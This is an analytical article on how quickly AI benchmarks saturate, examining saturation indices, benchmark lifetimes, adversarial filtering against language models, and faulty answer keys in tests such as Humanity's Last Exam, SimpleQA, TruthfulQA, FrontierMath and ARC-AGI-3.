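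The result for size follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower index even if every model's score is unchanged. Quadrupling the number of questions doubles R², which turns an index of 0.70 into 0.49. Larger tests do resolve smaller differences, which is a good reason to build them, but the correlation is not independent evidence of this.

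Several supposed safeguards against saturation had no detectable effect. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with private test sets did no better than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that privacy helps. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this comparison could hardly have detected a benefit. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that result would have occurred by chance about 6% of the time.

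Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but the main text claims only that expert and adversarial design "may improve robustness". The claim about adversarial design rests on a few examples. HellaSwag, WinoGrande, DROP and Adversarial NLI are among the 60 benchmarks studied, but the study didn't record whether a model helped to select the questions, so it can't compare filtered benchmarks with the rest.

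Akhtar and colleagues give the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of an expert-designed benchmark that has lasted, and list them as unsaturated. But in November 2026 the ARC Prize organisation verified a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### The index applied to HellaSwag

The index can give results far from common sense, as HellaSwag's official leaderboard shows. The five best scores Zellers and colleagues list there are 95.3%, 85.6%, 85.2%, 83.7% and 82.2%. The test has about 10,000 questions, and the square root of that number is 100.

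SE = √( 0.953 × 0.047/100 + 0.822 × 0.178/100 ) ≈ 0.0437

R = (0.953 − 0.822) / 0.0437 ≈ 3.00

index = exp(−3.00²) ≈ 0.0001

The best score on HellaSwag is 0.3 points below the human baseline and within five points of perfect, yet the index places its saturation far inside the very low range.

This is because the list mixes two generations of models. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, while the other four entries date from July 2019 to March 2020, and at least two of them are versions of RoBERTa. The 13-point spread therefore measures three years of progress in language models, not HellaSwag's ability to separate today's best ones. Before GPT-4 was added, the top five scores ranged from 75.4% to 85.6% and the index was 0.03. With GPT-4, the index fell to 0.0001, just as the best model matched human performance.

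The result would be very different for models of one generation. If five models of GPT-4's standard had scored between 94.3% and 95.3%, the index would be 0.90, which is very high. But if the calculation used all 10,000 questions instead of the square root of that number, the same scores would give an index of 0.00004, because a one-point difference on 10,000 questions is about three standard errors and therefore probably real. For a test of this size, the choice between these two counts can determine the result.

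To avoid the problems that old leaderboards cause, Akhtar and colleagues used only five models, which helped exclude outdated ones, and looked for leaderboards that people still updated. They may well have used other scores for HellaSwag as a result. Anyone who applies the index still has to check the models' dates first. A sensible rule would be to compare only models released within, say, a year of each other.

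### Unfinished benchmarks and silent leaderboards

Any average lifetime also depends on how it counts benchmarks that haven't reached the end point. If the end point is matching the human baseline, SWAG lasted about 11 months, GLUE about 15 and HellaSwag 46 (counting GPT-4's small shortfall as a tie), for an average of 24 months. This leaves out DROP and WinoGrande, which had gone unmatched for 48 and 30 months at their last scores given above. Even if both had been matched on those dates, the average would be 30 months, so the true figure must be higher.

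Leaving out unfinished benchmarks can also create a false trend. By December 2026, a benchmark released in January 2026 can have finished only if it lasted less than a year. Averaging only the finished benchmarks will therefore make recent ones look short-lived, even if lifetimes have not changed. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts each of these patients as having lived at least that long. None of the four studies applies this method to benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues and Ott and colleagues describe how scores change over time, and the other two studies measure benchmarks at a single point in time.

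Abandoned benchmarks are harder to handle. Ott and colleagues class a benchmark as disbanded from the year after which nobody reports results on it. They found few such cases before 2020 and many afterwards, but some of the later ones were probably still in use, because the data ended in mid-2022 and a gap of a year or so is enough for a benchmark to seem disbanded. Survival analysis would count an abandoned benchmark as unfinished, which is valid only if researchers drop benchmarks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In practice they probably drop solved benchmarks and hopelessly hard ones first.

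Faulty questions also make it harder to tell when a benchmark is saturated, because they lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The 42% appears to be the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranked as most likely to be faulty, since the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50". It can't be the error rate of the whole test, because GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023. Treating it as that error rate would put GSM8K's ceiling near 58% and lead a test maker to conclude that models had passed it years ago.

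### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Many recent sources assert that benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts older image tests such as MNIST and ImageNet, which drove progress for years, with a present cycle of months, but gives no measurements. Stanford HAI states that models take months to saturate tests meant to last for years. Later in the same chapter, it says that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years. The two statements may be true of different tests, but neither is supported by a fitted trend.

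In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among people who build benchmarks, the host suggests that most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, is less pessimistic. He cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, which he thinks saturated only in the winter of 2025, two years later. Akhtar and colleagues list scores from 87.7% down to 82.9% on GPQA's hardest part, and their formula gives a saturation index of about 0.8, which fits Burnham's judgement.

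The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is a more recent example with a clear end point. The best score on it was about 5% at launch in July 2025. Its 14-month lifetime ended in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These lifetimes are short, but not obviously shorter than SWAG's 11 months or GLUE's 15. The evidence that lifetimes have declined over the long term is stronger if the comparison starts with MNIST, as Kiela and colleagues' in effect does. A few hand-picked benchmarks with different end points aren't enough to establish whether lifetimes have shortened since BERT.

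The best statistical hint comes from the age groups that Akhtar and colleagues compared. If about 43% of benchmarks saturated in roughly their first year and the rest kept saturating at the same rate, more than 90% would be saturated after five years, but only 54.5% of the benchmarks older than five years were. The data fit two explanations. Newer benchmarks may saturate much faster than older ones did at the same age, or the old benchmarks in the sample may be unusually durable, because developers tend to stop reporting tests that no longer distinguish their models.

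Published claims about models seem to age at a similar pace. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had weakened or no longer held within 15 months of publication. This is only indirect evidence about benchmark lifetimes, because a finding can fail for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's ceiling.

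Some test makers respond by designing benchmarks on which models initially score lower. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and calls a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. But the starting score alone is a weak predictor of how long a benchmark lasts. WinoGrande started at 79.1%, and scores were still below its human baseline 30 months later, while FrontierMath's hardest tier started at about 5% and lasted less than half as long.

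The timing of a benchmark's release matters at least as much. Burnham describes progress as coming in bursts, with GPT-4, then with models trained to reason at length, and then with coding agents. Each burst saturated a group of benchmarks at once. His colleague Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, and models solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. GPQA, by contrast, came out before the reasoning models and lasted about a year after they arrived.

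## Benchmarks filtered against large language models

Since 2021, test makers have also used large language models as adversaries. Well-known examples include TruthfulQA, BIG-Bench Hard, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on all four have risen since release. But Humanity's Last Exam, which has the strictest filter, has remained unsaturated longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, two hard tests whose makers relied less, or not at all, on model failures.

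### Four filtering rules

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer incorrectly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested these questions on the largest version of GPT-3, sampled several answers to each, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. Using what they learned about GPT-3's errors, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model, so only about half of the 817 questions were filtered.

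Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard (2022) by selecting whole tasks instead of single questions. They started with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and kept 23 on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their other criteria, which were mostly practical, such as excluding tasks with too few examples or no human score.

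SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paid trainers to write each question and look at four answers from OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4. The trainers could continue with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This is a lenient filter, since a question could pass even if the other three answers were right.

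*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each draft question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question went on to graduate-level reviewers only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go on even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

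### Launch scores and models outside the filter

A filter this strict would give the models used in it launch scores near zero, however able they were. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". Their records give a rough idea of how much the filter contributed. Experts made over 70,000 attempts at writing a question, and about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed to answer. At least one model therefore answered correctly on roughly four attempts in five. Many attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, so this isn't a fair sample of expert questions, but that share is far above the single-digit scores at launch.

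The exam's launch results include several models that had no part in the filter:

| Model | In the filter? | Full exam | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | | 8.5% |
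| o3-mini (high effort) | No | | 13.4% |

The models used to filter the questions scored above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next. A question that o1 gets right half the time has an even chance of passing o1's check, and o1 may then answer it correctly in the final test. Phan and colleagues chose to keep such questions and warned that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

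Models outside the filter had little advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored less than a point above o1, and Grok 2 scored below three of the four adversaries in the table. Only o3-mini was clearly ahead, and nearly all of its lead came from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. Most of the difficulty was therefore common to the models of early 2025, as one would expect when up to six models from three companies had to fail each question.

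The filter also distorts the calibration results. Phan and colleagues prompted each model to state its confidence, and report calibration errors (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of more than 70 points for every model, which they interpret as severe overconfidence. But a model that states 90% confidence in each answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. On a test made up only of its mistakes, it would still state 90% confidence and would always be wrong. Models that weren't used in the filter had errors almost as large, but they tend to miss the same questions as the models that were, so the same selection probably distorts their figures too.

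Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models on SimpleQA to check whether its questions were hard only for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, GPT-4o 38.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, 42.7%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the test was probably hard for leading models generally. This seems right, although Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%.

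When TruthfulQA was released, the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The questions had been filtered against the largest GPT-3, so the filter could have caused this pattern by selecting questions that model got wrong. But the pattern also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family, whose largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models also did better on control questions that had the same wording but no misconception. Lin and colleagues proposed that larger models had learned people's false beliefs more thoroughly, which fits these results better than an effect of the filter.

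### How the scores rose

BIG-Bench Hard is the closest to a repeat of SWAG. When Suzgun and colleagues asked models to answer directly, the models beat the average human rater on only a few of the 23 tasks. When the same models wrote out their reasoning step by step, scores rose without any new training, and OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 tasks. The filter had selected tasks that were hard for models answering directly, so part of the difficulty came from how the models were used. SWAG's first scores had a similar weakness because they came from systems with frozen pretrained features.

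By February 2025, the newest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and developers had stopped reporting their scores on it, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement. The paper adds that guessing already earned a high score, since eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five.

Later scores for TruthfulQA are harder to compare because it has both a free-answer and a multiple-choice form. The figures that Akhtar and colleagues used for their saturation index allow an estimate of recent scores. The gap between their best and fifth-best models was 6.7 points, or 0.78 standard errors by their formula. Since that standard error depends only on the two scores and the number of questions, the gap implies scores of about 91% and 84%. If these are free-answer scores, the best model was close to the human score of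 94%.

The free-answer score also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always said this would score 100%. A rise in the truthfulness score alone could therefore come partly from more cautious answers. Lin and colleagues' best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human participant.

Progress on SimpleQA was slower up to 2025. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models on a corrected set of 1,000 questions that September. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of correct answers among all questions with the share among attempted questions. A year earlier, o1-preview had scored 44.8 on the same measure with the original questions.

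Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, which was probably slightly too optimistic. The same calculation as for TruthfulQA gives about 38% for the best model in Akhtar and colleagues' data, most of which probably dates from around that time. By about August 2026 the best score was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, according to *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

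None of these figures shows a jump like BERT's on SWAG, though scores taken a year or more apart could easily hide one.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath began in late 2024 with research-level mathematics problems, on which the best models scored about 2%. Models soon reached 10% to 25% on its first three tiers, and Epoch AI commissioned a harder fourth. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a Tier 4 author, explains that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, too long to guess. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of the tier's 50 problems as short research projects, some of which AI might not solve for decades.

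Tier 4 was meant to beat the models of 2025, and Epoch AI may also have tried draft problems on them, so it is not a clean example of an unfiltered test. Still, a small group of mathematicians wrote each Tier 4 problem to be a piece of research, whereas the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were the ones that models missed out of thousands of submissions.

The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents with no limit on computation, solved 23 of the 48 unpublished problems. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of the tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. Some of the rise after May may come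 from the revision. But Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers, so the Tier 4 problems, which were supposed to last for decades, were no longer harder for it.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all of the original problems and solutions, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). A verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. Privileged access can't explain most of the rise on Tier 4, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 88%.

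*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a better comparison because its selection rules are based on how people and random play perform. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, and players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and considered including it only if at least two of them finished every level. The developers also rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation wanted games that are easy for people and hard for AI, but its selection rules don't require any particular model to fail.

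The best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, nevertheless scored only 0.5%. Much of this comes from the scoring rule. A model that finishes a level earns

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1%. In practice the foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, where the score would be 4%. A launch score near zero can therefore come from a demanding metric, with no filter at all.

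*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on very easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to answer four related questions correctly on every repeated attempt, the average fell to 85.8%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how people run the model. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with added software that researchers had written for such games. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that such software doesn't carry over to new games, and it excludes results that use it from its official leaderboard.

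In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard setup, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

| Benchmark | Selected by model failure? | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
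| TruthfulQA | About half the questions, against GPT-3 | 58% (September 2021) | About 91%, estimated from 2026 study |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Whole tasks, against the best models of 2022 | Above the average person on only a few tasks when answering directly (2022) | Above 90% (February 2025) |
| SimpleQA | Yes, mostly against GPT-4 | 42.7% correct (November 2024) | 55.6 on a corrected version (September 2025) |
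| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes, against up to six models | 8.0%, or 13.4% on text only (January 2025) | 55.5% (about August 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Possibly in part | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup (November 2026) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which was not filtered against models, rose from almost zero to 79% in eight months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which was filtered, took about 19 months to reach 55%. Filtering therefore isn't necessary for scores to rise quickly, and a strict filter doesn't guarantee that they will. This is evidence against filtering as the main cause of fast saturation, but it doesn't show that filtering slows saturation, because ARC-AGI-3 came out more than a year later and was tested on much stronger models.

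A benchmark's subject probably matters more. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can master any field in which they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Answers in mathematics and puzzle games can be checked this way, so developers can train models on many similar problems. Such practice helps less with an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy, because the model needs to have learned that particular fact in training.

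### Faulty answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam may also have risen more slowly because some of its official answers are wrong. A filter that keeps questions models miss will keep nearly every question with a faulty key, since a model that gives the true answer counts as having failed. If e is the share of faulty keys among the submitted questions, and m is the share of sound questions that all the models miss, the share of faulty keys after filtering is

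e / (e + (1 − e) × m)

If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a faulty answer key that no model happened to match, all 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. This share grows as the models improve. If the models missed only 5% of the sound questions, faulty ones would make up 38% of those that passed.

Reviewers can remove some questions with wrong answers, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

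Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits. They removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused problems in a first sample of 200, then drew a second sample and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, they found about 18%. That figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They also pointed to cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper.

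The reply explains a good part of the gap between 18% and 30%, but even the 15.4% it concedes is large on a test where the leading models are often a few points apart. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Some disputed keys are presumably correct, so the practical ceiling is uncertain, but it could be as low as about 85%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

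SimpleQA started with fewer errors, by its makers' estimate. Two trainers had to reach the same answer independently, and Wei and colleagues then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The third trainer's answers matched the official ones 94.4% of the time. After reading the mismatches, the team found real faults in 2.8% of the questions, including one about the date of Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable websites disagree. Haas and colleagues still found enough incorrect labels, repeated questions and overrepresented topics to justify rebuilding the set.

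For TruthfulQA, one outside researcher disagreed with 7% of the sampled reference answers, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of a second researcher's answers false. They suspected that both researchers had made mistakes because they were short of time, and argued that this many errors wouldn't affect their main results. That was reasonable when the best model was 36 points behind the human score, but now that models score near 91%, doubtful reference answers could account for most of their remaining errors.

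### Dynabench and the cost of rebuilding

HellaSwag had proposed that benchmarks should evolve with the models. To try to do this continuously, Kiela and colleagues launched a web platform, Dynabench, alongside their study of saturation. It used the same procedure as Adversarial NLI, with a newer model as the adversary in each round, but covered more tasks, starting with language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

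According to *Dynatask* (2022), a Stanford team used the platform to collect later rounds of a sentiment dataset, and others started work on quiz questions and questions about images. One group used only the leaderboard and model hosting, without collecting any data. The makers of the four filtered benchmarks above collected their data without the platform.

Continuous collection has the same biases as filtering and adds others. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* points out that writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of the current model and fill the test with rare cases. In 2023, most Dynabench tasks still lacked a human score, so a low model score could result from either hard or bad questions.

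Each round also gets more expensive as models improve. In 2019, crowd workers got BERT-Large to make a confirmed mistake in 18% of their attempts. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar success rate, about 19%, but most of them were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered them co-authorship of the paper and $500,000 in prizes, which works out to $200 per public question, compared with about 20 cents per question for SWAG.

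Scores on different versions of a benchmark also aren't comparable. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of their exam, HLE-Rolling, alongside the fixed one, so that researchers can switch to it when models approach the highest possible score. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index as they age, and in October 2026 it added a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

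An easier way to refresh a benchmark is to delete the questions that no longer distinguish between models. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) removes 90% of the questions that seven open models all answer correctly with high confidence, and keeps a random tenth to check that later models haven't lost the skills involved. It also removes near-duplicates and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone. On the ARC science questions, this cut the set from 3,530 to 1,097 and lowered the best model's score from 93.9% to 83.0%.

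The ranking of the 11 tested models barely changed. This was largely inevitable for the models used in the filter, since deleting a question they all get right lowers each one's count of correct answers by one. But the five models outside the filter also kept nearly the same ranks. Unlike a filter based on one adversary's mistakes, this method doesn't push any particular model to the bottom of the ranking. An old test filtered this way takes less computation to run and shows more clearly how much room for improvement remains, but the method can't add harder questions.
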